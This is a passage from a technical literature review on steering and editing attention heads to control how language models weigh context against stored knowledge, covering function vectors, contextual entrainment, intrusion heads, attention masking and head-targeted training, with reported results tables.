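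SpARE worked best in the middle layers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds the same broad pattern in four models, where control was weaker or less stable in very early and very late layers. It is less clear exactly which layers to edit. Zhao and colleagues edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, while *REAL* (2025) also found layers 5, 11 and 12 useful.

### Starting a task without examples

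Steering can also amplify the usual effect of a few-shot prompt. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples, worked even better in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J. A vector from 100 heads raised Llama's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The choice of heads matters. In GPT-J, the function vector achieved 57.5% accuracy, while adding the average activation for a whole layer achieved only 9.5%.

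A function vector can override the wording of a prompt. Todd and colleagues took a vector from prompts that paired words with their opposites and added it at the end of the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J then gave the opposite of the word 53% of the time, up from 2%. The vector works best when added about a third of the way through the model and has little effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers the task and later layers carry it out.

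Function vectors are less reliable across models than these results suggest. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested them and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models did not improve, and some got worse. Specifying a task may also take more than one direction. In a test with several kinds of factual relation, *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) traces most of the examples' effect to a 73-dimensional space. One direction can more easily represent a choice between two sources than a choice among many tasks.

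### Injecting a question or a fact

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, extended this approach to questions about documents. They traced each answer back through the model to estimate how much each head contributed. In-context heads contribute more when the model answers from a false document, and parametric heads contribute more when it answers from memory with no document. The two groups correspond roughly to context heads and memory heads.

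They divided the in-context heads further into task heads, which draw on the question, and retrieval heads, which draw on the answer in the document. Their method seems to find important heads better than looking at attention alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 20 in-context heads hurt performance on document questions about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention.

Kahardipraja and colleagues then tested whether each kind of head could produce its supposed effect on demand:

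- They took task heads' outputs while the model read a question about one person, such as what the person's job was. They added these outputs to a run on another person's biography with no question, and checked whether the model gave that person's job.
- They took parametric heads' outputs from a statement about one person and added them to a question about someone else, to see if the first person's details appeared in the answer.
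- They hid a poem's title in a biography and raised the retrieval heads' attention to it, to see if the model would copy it.

The table gives the percentage of the expected answer's words that appeared in the output, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from 40 task heads | 94.8 (18.0) | 88.5 (9.5) | 88.0 (7.5) |
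| Vectors from 50 parametric heads | 38.8 (6.7) | 44.0 (13.0) | 34.8 (6.8) |
| More attention from 40 retrieval heads | 93.5 (15.9) | 97.0 (8.6) | 87.4 (3.9) |

Injecting a question or forcing a copy was much easier than injecting a fact. Yu and colleagues also had difficulty strengthening stored answers, which is consistent with this.

The task heads did not transfer to translation, so Kahardipraja and colleagues repeated their search with translation prompts and found a separate set of 15 heads that worked across several language pairs. Removing the in-context heads made the model worse at answering from memory, presumably because it also uses them to process the question.

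### Strengthening attention to the relevant passage

Raising attention can also help a model find the right document among many. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents, only one of which was relevant. They scored each head by how much it attended to the relevant document while the model wrote its answer, and called the highest-scoring ones contextual heads. Only 37 of the model's 672 heads scored above 0.1, and only 5 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 retrieval heads.

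First, they used labels to identify the relevant document and changed how much attention heads gave it. If a head gives that document a share $\pi$ of its attention, the edit changes the share to $\pi^\tau$ and rescales the rest so that the total is still 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a share of 0.2 becomes about 0.85. Applying this to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% the model achieved with the relevant document alone. Shifting attention away from the document lowered accuracy to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document. Editing up to 20 random heads made almost no difference.

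An operator doesn't normally have such labels, so Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors for each head, which they call focus directions. One changes what the head searches for, and the other changes how each token matches that search. With the best settings, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from labels. The comparison may somewhat understate how well focus directions work, because some of the supposedly irrelevant documents also contain reasonable answers. At about three times the best strength, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

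The focus directions seem to increase attention to the context in general more than they improve selection of the relevant document. Most of the extra attention was shifted from the first tokens of the prompt, where heads tend to put unused attention. Attention to irrelevant documents did not fall, and sometimes rose slightly. This may be because the training prompts contained only the relevant document, so the vectors were not trained to distinguish it from irrelevant ones.

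Gains were small on a broader set of long-context tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried four settings on five models with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. Each model's best setting raised its overall average by less than one point. With prompts twice as long, two of the five models did not improve at any setting. Some tasks did benefit. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 48% to 63% on one search task. Others improved only when the directions were reversed, so an operator would need to tune the setting for each task.

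### One setting for a whole prompt

Minder and colleagues give an example of why a fixed setting is a problem. A user asks a model to summarise a newspaper's opinion article and then criticise its argument. The summary should follow the article closely, but the criticisms should draw more on other knowledge. An operator could change the setting between the two requests, but not easily within a single answer that needs both settings. Minder and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work. They also leave open whether their direction affects instruction-following, so its value against prompt injection is unknown.

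With these methods, as with PH3 and JuICE, someone else must decide when to trust the context, although models contain some useful signals. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from the middle layers to detect when a passage conflicts with stored knowledge. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained another classifier on retrieval heads to detect whether an answer came from the document or from memory. It scored at least 0.94, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Either classifier could prompt a closer check, but an operator would still need other evidence, such as the document's date and publisher, to judge whether the document is correct.

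*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) also adjusts reliance on context continuously, but uses small auxiliary models instead of internal activations. It finds that models have more trouble choosing between a passage and what they learned in training when the two differ only slightly, so subtle errors may be especially hard to handle.

### Longer answers and new prompts

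Minder and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and Zhao and colleagues edited only the last position before the answer. Neither experiment shows whether a model would keep to the chosen source over several paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues say their results may not extend to long answers or complex reasoning.

Research on steering other behaviours suggests what might go wrong. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) observes that a fixed steering strength can be too weak for some inputs and make the text incoherent for others. Its method adjusts the strength to each input and reportedly produces coherent text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains steering methods to imitate the effect of a written instruction. Its best versions compare well with other steering methods on three tests of long-form writing, but the paper notes that steering in general still struggles to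 beat prompting.

One advantage of steering over a written instruction is that its strength is adjustable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses steering to reduce or increase the effect of a scenario's details on a model's moral judgments, while modestly reducing the model's other abilities. The paper reports that it is hard to word an instruction that does the same reliably across scenarios.

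More generally, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that steering vectors often transfer well, but that some fail after reasonable changes to the prompt. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often had the opposite effect on individual inputs.

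There is no agreed way to predict these failures. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations were further apart. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours such as personality traits and writing styles, finds that separation does not predict success. An operator would therefore have to test a direction on the kinds of documents and questions it will be used with, and measure how many answers it makes worse as well as the average gain.

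## Can a model be made to ignore irrelevant text and still use relevant text?

Editing attention heads can make a model partly ignore irrelevant text, at least in models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For one kind of fact, switching off 36 heads almost stopped a model from favouring words just because they had appeared in the prompt. Stopping about ten heads from reading the context recovers roughly half of the accuracy lost to irrelevant passages. There is less evidence that an edited model still uses relevant text, and results are mixed when a prompt contains both relevant and irrelevant text.

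Distraction is still a serious problem for much stronger models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories and misleadingly similar passages to tasks from 11 datasets. Leading models' performance fell by up to 80%. Agents often made the errors worse by relying too heavily on noisy tool outputs, and giving a model more computation before it answered lowered its performance further.

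### Words that become likelier because they appeared

Contextual entrainment is the rise in a token's logit merely because the token has already appeared in the prompt. It resembles the copying done by induction heads, but Niu and colleagues point out two differences. First, entrainment doesn't need an earlier token to recur as a cue, as induction does. If "Bananas are yellow" comes before "Greece is located in", the logit of "yellow" rises even though neither "Bananas" nor "are" recurs. Second, the strength of entrainment depends on meaning, whereas induction works much the same way on random tokens as on real text. For example, "Japan is in Africa" promotes "Africa" more strongly than "Japan is in Asia" promotes "Asia".

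The same attention head can copy from both relevant and irrelevant text. Kukreja and colleagues removed the matching cue from prompts and measured how much heads still promoted the earlier token. Induction heads kept at most 4% of their effect. Heads that copy from irrelevant text kept 7% to 26%, so they also copied much more strongly with a cue.

Niu and colleagues measured how Llama-3.1-8B's logits changed when they put different kinds of text before a factual question.

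| Text before the question | Distracting word | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A true statement of the same kind | +4.08 | +0.75 |
| A true statement of another kind | +4.92 | −1.23 |
| One random word | +4.01 | −1.17 |

The distracting word gains at least 4 logits in every row, which multiplies its odds by more than 50, but its average probability after a statement of another kind was still only about 0.3%. The correct answer gains or loses support depending on whether the text is relevant. Entrainment heads are linked to the rise of the distracting word, and intrusion heads to the correct answer's loss of support, so editing one set of heads may not fix the other problem.

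Entrainment may not disappear in larger models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) compares Cerebras-GPT models of different sizes. After a false statement, the distracting word's logit rose by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. But after irrelevant text, it rose by 3.02 in the smallest and 4.61 in the largest, and its rise after random text more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

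### Finding entrainment heads with learned switches

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues let an optimiser choose which ones to switch off. They call the result a mask, but it zeroes whole heads and does not block attention to particular tokens. For each kind of fact, the search works as follows:

1. Give each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch with an adjustable probability of being off.
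2. Draw a setting for every switch and run the model on prompts that contain a distracting statement, with zero in place of the output of every head that is off.
3. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the loss
$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{distractor}) - \ell(\text{correct}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected share of heads switched off}),$$
where $\ell$ is a logit and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for removing more heads.
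4. Repeat for 500 passes through the training prompts, then keep the version with the best balance between a large effect and a small number of heads.

A two-position switch has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the search uses a smooth version of each switch to calculate the adjustments. Because the search tests heads in combination, it can find heads that matter only as a group. Jin and colleagues scored each head separately in their search for memory and context heads.

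For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows average logits on test prompts that played no part in the search.

| | All heads on, no distractor | All heads on, distractor | 36 heads off, no distractor | 36 heads off, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |

With the heads off, the distracting statement raises its own word by 0.14 instead of 4.24. It still raises the correct answer, by 1.72 with the heads off and 1.17 with them on, because a sentence about another country's capital also works as an example of the task. This is good evidence that the edit is selective, since it removes almost all of the harmful effect and leaves the helpful one.

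However, the correct capital was already the model's first choice, with an average rank of 1.00 before and after the edit. The edit changed the logits greatly, but there were no wrong answers for it to correct.

Side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on spelling correction and translation, each demonstrated with one to five examples, fell by 0.2 to 3 percentage points. The average over ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although the virology score fell by almost five points. The results for other kinds of fact are harder to interpret. For all fifteen kinds, the correct answer is in the edited model's top three exactly as often as in its top ten, which looks like a mistake in the published table. First-choice accuracy fell from 72% to 54.5% on which country a landmark is in, but rose from 37% to 60% on countries' languages. Niu and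 colleagues consider this measure too unstable to use because some questions have several valid answers. They included no test designed to check whether the edited model could still look up an answer in its prompt.

### Does each kind of fact have its own entrainment heads?

Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of fact and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as that between a country and its capital. If so, the edit would be hard to use, because an operator would have to know which relation each question was about, and a single retrieved document can contain dozens of relations.

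The paper's own results leave room for doubt about whether different relations need different heads. Switching off the heads found for capitals worked almost as well on questions about largest cities as switching off the heads found for those questions, but much less well on questions about which company makes a product. The search is also noisy. Five repeats on capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads, and the Jaccard similarity between any two of these sets was only 0.32 to 0.55. This is far above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance, but low enough that searches on two relations could return different heads even if the same heads would work for both.

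Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked directly for heads shared across relations. They measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence after seeing it in the prompt, as the average change in log-probability per token. In each of six models, they ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and counted a head as shared if at least eight of the 16 searches switched it off. Shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The search put no further pressure on copying once the model preferred its original answer to the copied sentence, and it penalised changes to the predictions the model makes without context.

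The table gives averages over the six models. The accuracy columns show the change from the unedited models, which averaged 77.5% without a distracting sentence and 60.7% with one.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy, no distracting sentence | Accuracy, distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Found for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |
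| Shared | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

An entrainment of 2.02 makes each token of the distracting sentence about 7.5 times as likely on average, and an entrainment of 1.11 makes it about three times as likely. Switching off the heads found for each relation almost eliminates the effect, but it does more general damage than switching off the shared heads. As a result, when there is a distracting sentence, the model answers better with the shared heads switched off.

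Switching off the shared heads halved entrainment but recovered only 3.8 of the 16.8 points of accuracy that the models lost to the distracting sentence. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the sentence reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 7.8%, and the edit raised it to 9.3%. When there was no distracting sentence, the edit lowered this model's accuracy by 8.7 points. Instruction-tuned models lost almost nothing in that condition, so Liu and Chu's statement that the edit doesn't hurt performance is fair for those models but too strong for base models.

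### A recovery of more than 100 percent

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied the same question using 19 relation types in four families, from countries and their capitals to animals and their categories. A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it makes the model more likely to complete the second with "Tokyo".

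Their measure starts from the margin $M$, the correct answer's logit minus the distracting word's. The loss caused by the distractor is $D = M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}$. If switching off a set of heads changes the distracted margin to $M_{\text{edited}}$, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{edited}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{D}.$$

Suppose "Beijing" leads "Tokyo" by 6 logits without the distracting first sentence and by 2 with it, so $D = 4$. An edit that raises the lead to 5 has a recovery of 0.75, and one that restores it to 6 has a recovery of 1. An edit that raises it to 8 has a recovery of 1.5. A recovery above 1 is not a better repair than a recovery of 1, because the edit has pushed the lead past its value without the distractor.

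In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 80 heads chosen from a mixture of all the relation types gave an average recovery of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for sets of 80 heads chosen separately for each type. Switching off random heads gave slightly negative recoveries. These results show that one set of heads can work across all the types, but the shared set's higher score is no reason to prefer it, because both scores overshoot.

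Most of the overshoot may be unrelated to the distractor. Switching off the shared set of heads raised the distracted margin by 4.90 logits on average, about one more than the average loss of 3.86. Zheng and Shi also report a figure for harm on prompts without a distractor, which seems to mean that switching off the same heads raised the margin by 0.99 there too. If so, the edit removes roughly the whole effect of the distractor and adds a general preference for the correct answer over the distracting word.

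A gentler edit supports the idea that these heads carry much of the distractor's influence. Zheng and Shi ran 100 prompts without the distracting sentence, saved the shared heads' outputs at the last position, and inserted them into runs with the sentence. This recovered 60% of the lost margin, both by raising the correct answer's logit and by lowering the distracting word's.

A better reason to use the shared set is that turning it off has fewer side effects. With no distractor present, Llama gave the right answer among its top three for 82.9% of questions in a separate collection of facts. The figure was 84.1% with the shared heads off. Turning off the 80 heads found for capitals instead lowered it to 72.3%, and accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to fell from 86% to 42%. Zheng and Shi suggest that searching on one relation also picks out heads that the model needs for ordinary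 recall, while searching on a mixture favours heads that help everywhere.

Their finding that 75 of the 80 shared heads turned up in at least one of the 19 separate searches is weaker evidence for a shared core than it seems, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of them by chance. The average overlap is more convincing, since a typical separate search found 33 of the shared heads and chance would give about six. Transfer is stronger evidence still. Heads found for one relation raised the margin by 4.7 logits on the same relation and by 2.8 on relations from a different family.

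Some heads promote repeated words across many relations, and others add to the effect for particular relations. Among sets of 80 heads, Zheng and Shi got the highest recovery, 1.55, by combining 40 shared heads with 20 specific to the family and 20 specific to the relation. An operator who doesn't know what users will ask should start with the shared heads, but a small set may not be enough, since the top 20 shared heads gave a recovery of only 0.21.

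Zheng and Shi's recovery figures cover only prompts in which the distractor reduced the margin by at least half a logit, so they leave out cases where the earlier statement helped. In separate tests of whether the model could still use context, turning off the shared heads did not affect spelling or translation from examples. On 272 prompts that also included made-up mappings, top-choice accuracy stayed at 31.6%, but the share of prompts with the correct answer in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

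### Why irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues studied how the correct answer itself loses support when irrelevant text comes before a question such as "The capital of Germany is". They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL.

The correct answer's logit usually falls when unrelated text, such as a sentence about computers, comes before a prompt about Germany. The model still seems to recall facts about Germany, since feed-forward blocks add them at the word "Germany" with or without the unrelated sentence. The middle-layer heads that retrieve answers from the context also give unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for an answer stated in the context.

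The fall in the correct answer's logit matters less than its size suggests, because a model's choice depends on differences between logits. In Llama, short irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45, but reduced its lead over the strongest competitor by only 0.28. In Pythia, the lead shrank by almost as much as the logit fell. In Qwen, short irrelevant text raised the correct answer's logit.

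Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads involved in the loss by ranking them on an intrusion score, averaged over short and long passages. The score combines attention to irrelevant text with lost support for the correct answer. In Llama, 17 of the top 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

They then split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. In GPT-2 XL, 20 intrusion heads together lost 2.95 logits of support for the correct answer. The irrelevant text directly accounts for only 0.04 of this loss. Most of the rest comes from weaker contributions by the subject of the question (1.08) and the words that state the relation, such as "capital" (1.41). As in the worked example of a single head, attention to the irrelevant text leaves less for the question.

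This account fits some models better than others. The same calculation for Llama gives a loss of only 0.06. Much of the loss also disappears when the baseline is neutral filler of the same length instead of no text, so a good part of the damage seems to come from the added length, whatever the text is about. The models still promote distracting words relative to this baseline, so that effect depends on content.

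### Masking compared with restoring outputs

One way to undo the effect of irrelevant text is to run the model without it, save the attention heads' outputs at the last position, and substitute them into the run that includes the text. Kukreja and colleagues first did this for every head in the middle third of the layers. In four of the five models, it reversed 41% to 90% of the drop in the correct answer's logit, but on prompts that stated the answer, it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of having the answer there. In Qwen, it removed 33% of that benefit and did not help with long irrelevant passages. Replacing the outputs of so many heads mostly makes the model behave as though it had no context.

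Stopping the same middle-layer heads from attending to the context raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Presumably this did little because the irrelevant text had already changed these heads' inputs by other routes.

Restoring the outputs of only the top 20 intrusion heads was more selective. It recovered 22% to 74% of the loss from long irrelevant passages and outperformed several matched sets of other heads. It removed no more than 16% of the benefit of helpful context in four models, but 41% in Qwen. The method still requires a second run on a clean prompt, which could be used directly instead.

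Masking the intrusion heads' attention to the context at the last position doesn't require a second run. For this edit, Kukreja and colleagues did not mask heads that also scored highly for retrieving answers from helpful context. When the context stated the answer, masking 20 intrusion heads reduced the answer's probability by about 1% to 2%. Masking similar numbers of retrieval heads reduced it by 7% to 17%.

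On these short questions, the mask made the correct answer more likely in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, but slightly less likely in Llama after long irrelevant passages. There was no clear change in Qwen.

### Accuracy on longer problems

The mask did better on four tests that require a full answer. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten heads in each of four models using short factual questions, then kept the same heads for every test. Rescoring the heads on each new task selected at least nine of the same ten, so reusing them was reasonable. The table shows what percentage of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text each edit recovered.

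| Test and added text | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean state copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC: irrelevant steps in arithmetic problems | 57.3 | 28.8 | 96.7 |
| GSM-IC: one irrelevant sentence in arithmetic problems | 58.5 | 27.8 | 108.8 |
| HotpotQA: paragraphs that don't support the answer | 48.5 | 29.5 | 85.5 |
| PubMedQA: irrelevant medical abstracts | 63.3 | 35.9 | 99.3 |
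| Average | 56.9 | 30.5 | 97.6 |

For example, Llama answered 68% of HotpotQA questions correctly when it had only the two supporting paragraphs. Adding eight other paragraphs reduced this to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%.

Masking 20 heads worked only about half as well. The larger set was the top 20 by intrusion score alone, and it included heads that also retrieve useful evidence. The drop therefore has more to do with masking those useful heads than with the number masked.

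The average of 56.9% is probably a little high. An appendix comparing all three edits on the same PubMedQA conditions reports a ten-head recovery of 45%, which would lower the overall average to about 52%. Results also varied widely between conditions. With eight extra HotpotQA paragraphs, the mask gained 20 to 34 points in every model. With four, it gained four points in Pythia, two in Mistral and none in Llama, and lost four in Qwen. Some of this variation may be chance, because the unedited scores on HotpotQA and PubMedQA are all even percentages, which suggests samples of about 50 questions.

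The 97.6% recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the correction comes close to making the model repeat its answer from a run without the irrelevant text. At each generated token, it replaces the whole residual stream at the last position with the one from that run. Kukreja and colleagues did this at layer 30 in three 32-layer models and at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen. These layers are so late that the residual stream there largely determines the next token. The researchers rightly describe the result as a reference point, not a usable defence.

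### Deciding what to ignore

Because the mask cannot judge relevance, an operator has to choose which text it covers, and there are two ways to do this.

The operator could mark only the irrelevant passages, but if they know which ones those are, deleting them would be simpler in most applications. The operator could also mark everything except the question and rely on the unmasked heads to find the evidence. Kukreja and colleagues tried this on short questions, with an irrelevant passage followed by a sentence that stated the answer. Masking all of the context made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The mask usually helped on HotpotQA, which also mixes supporting and irrelevant paragraphs, but Kukreja and colleagues do not make clear whether it covered the supporting paragraphs too.

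Labels such as "irrelevant" can also be wrong. Adding one supposedly irrelevant abstract to PubMedQA questions raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%. With the mask, accuracy fell to 57%, below its level without the abstract.

The equivalent test is missing for entrainment heads. Liu and Chu never used a context that contained the correct answer, and neither did Niu and colleagues in their main experiments. Switching off these heads, which promote words from the prompt, could plausibly make it harder for the model to quote a name from a document. A developer should test the edit on pages that contain the answer before using it in a system that answers questions from retrieved pages.

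Kukreja and colleagues did not test adversarial text. They chose attention heads using ordinary sentences and encyclopedia paragraphs, and filtered the paragraphs to exclude anything closely related to the question or its answer. Someone trying to mislead a model could use such related material to write a passage that looks exactly like the evidence the unmasked heads are meant to find.

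## Can training change what a model picks up from its context?

Training can make a model better at finding facts in a long prompt, worse at copying, or much less likely to imitate harmful examples. Training aimed at particular attention heads has produced some of these effects, though they don't always carry over to new tasks. So far, training the whole model on the desired behaviour, without targeting particular heads, has worked best for limiting what a model learns from harmful examples.

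Researchers use three kinds of training to try to change what a model picks up from its context. They can update only selected attention heads. They can use what they know about a circuit to produce or filter training data, and then let training change any weight. Or they can ignore circuits and train the whole model towards a target behaviour.

### Training only some heads

Few projects restrict training to chosen heads. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) does so in a model that describes pictures. It selects 32 heads linked to naming objects that aren't in the picture, and blocks updates to every other head. Even with this restriction, training also had the unintended effect of pushing the model towards shorter descriptions, because the captions used as good examples were shorter than the model's own.

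In text models, the closest work is on few-shot classification. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, trained models on prompts with four labelled examples, but their training objective ignores the model's answer. It looks only at heads that pay most of their attention to the examples' labels at the last position. For such a head, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = A \sum_{i \in \text{wrong labels}} a_i + B \sum_{i \in \text{right labels}} (1 - a_i),$$

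where $a_i$ is the attention on label $i$, and $A$ and $B$ set the balance between the two parts. Cho and colleagues call these induction heads, although their test would also admit other heads that read labels. The loss comes only from these heads, but training adjusts where every head in the model reads, since a change in an early layer can redirect a later head.

Training on 512 prompts raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy from 66.6% to 80.2% on the eight classification tasks it was trained on. The next table shows results on other tasks and compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer. The Llama-3-8B figures in the table are lower because that test used a compressed version of the model.

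| Model | Untrained | Trained on attention: same task | Trained on attention: other tasks | Trained on answers: same task | Trained on answers: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 64.3 | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 15B | 72.6 | 78.2 | 67.2 | 78.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3, 56B | 71.0 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 64.9 |

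Cho and colleagues' method made every model worse on other tasks, by up to 10 points, although they describe it as harmless. It did less damage than training on answers, but in three of the four models it also improved performance on the trained task less.

In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) trained far fewer parameters. They used 50 artificial examples in the format of the test to train one multiplier for the output of each attention head, or 1,024 in total for LongChat-7B. Accuracy at finding a number in a 31,000-token prompt rose from 32% to 80%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights, reached the same score with about 4,000 times as many parameters. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 42.5% to 42.3%.

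These multipliers seem to help with a particular task format more than with lookup in general. When Lee and colleagues trained them on finding common words in a long text, the multipliers also helped with finding frequent words but transferred poorly to tracking the values of variables. A developer whose prompts always look alike could use them to improve performance with little compute.

### RetMask: learning from a copy without retrieval heads

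Ma and Okazaki move DeCoRe's comparison with a damaged copy into training, so the finished model needs no second run. Their method, RetMask, works as follows:

1. Find the model's retrieval heads and zero them in a copy. This removes 40 heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79 from Qwen3-8B.
2. Give the intact model and the copy the same user requests, taken from a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and save both responses. Llama's training set has about 294,000 pairs.
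3. Train the intact model to prefer its own response to the copy's.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation. If $y^+$ is the intact model's response and $y^-$ the damaged copy's, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability before training, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one half as likely. The bracket is then $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

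The model learns to avoid the mistakes the damaged copy makes. In one case the copy garbled a company's name and address, and in another it ignored the output format the user had asked for. The training depends on contrasting good responses with these mistakes. When Ma and Okazaki trained Llama only to reproduce its own good responses, its score at 128,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, fell from 46.4 to 37.3.

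As a control, they made the damaged copy by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen non-retrieval heads. The table gives HELMET scores at the longest prompts they tested for each model.

| Model | Prompt length | Before training | Other heads zeroed | RetMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 128,000 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128,000 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 64,000 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 25.6 |
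| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 64,000 | 35.1 | 34.3 | 35.5 |

RetMask improved all four models, but only Llama gained more than a point. About a third of Llama's gain came from summaries, whose score rose from 27.8 to 33.5. That improvement probably has little to do with retrieval heads, because the control reached 34.6. The evidence that retrieval heads matter is stronger for writing answers with citations (3.1 to 5.3, against 3.5 for the control) and for ranking passages by relevance (13.7 to 18.2, against 11.4).

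For Qwen3, the lead over the control is only 0.1 points at this length, and each result comes from a single training run. In another control, Ma and Okazaki zeroed heads chosen at random from the whole model. They report this control's average for Qwen3 as 45.9 in one place and 45.4 in another, but the individual task scores average 44.9. It is therefore unclear whether the choice of heads mattered for Qwen3's longest prompts.

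Performance on shorter tasks declined little. Llama's accuracy fell from 71% to 68% on a programming test and rose from 25% to 33% on difficult science questions. The largest loss in any model was four points, for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on mathematics.

The method does not restrict training to retrieval heads, but they changed the most. The average retrieval score of Llama's 40 zeroed heads rose by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The training requests and responses averaged under 600 tokens combined, so strengthening lookup in long prompts does not require long training examples.

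The earlier *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) also started by switching off retrieval heads. It used these heads to study and reduce statements in long answers that the supplied documents don't support.

### More induction heads, but no better learning

Developers could also shape a circuit while it forms. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch and mixed short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, either in the same order, which rewards induction, or in reverse. A third version mixed both directions. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same amount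 of compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

The exercises did not make the models consistently better at learning from examples. On standard few-shot tests, the 1-billion-parameter models scored about the same with and without them (24.3% for the best version, 24.2% for natural text alone). On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained only on natural text was clearly the best at that size.

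Sabry and Belz say that the exercises reliably increased induction activity. This fits their results for the two smaller model sizes, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers. But at 1 billion parameters, the early peaks in induction were earlier and stronger in the model trained on natural text. In that model, 12 of the heads they examined showed some induction, compared with 6 in the best model trained with exercises. Reversed exercises produced almost no heads that copy backwards.

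They then removed the strongest induction head in each layer, which is 4% to 8% of all heads. The table shows the percentage change in few-shot accuracy on the 19 tasks, with the change from removing random heads in brackets.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
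| With forward exercises | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
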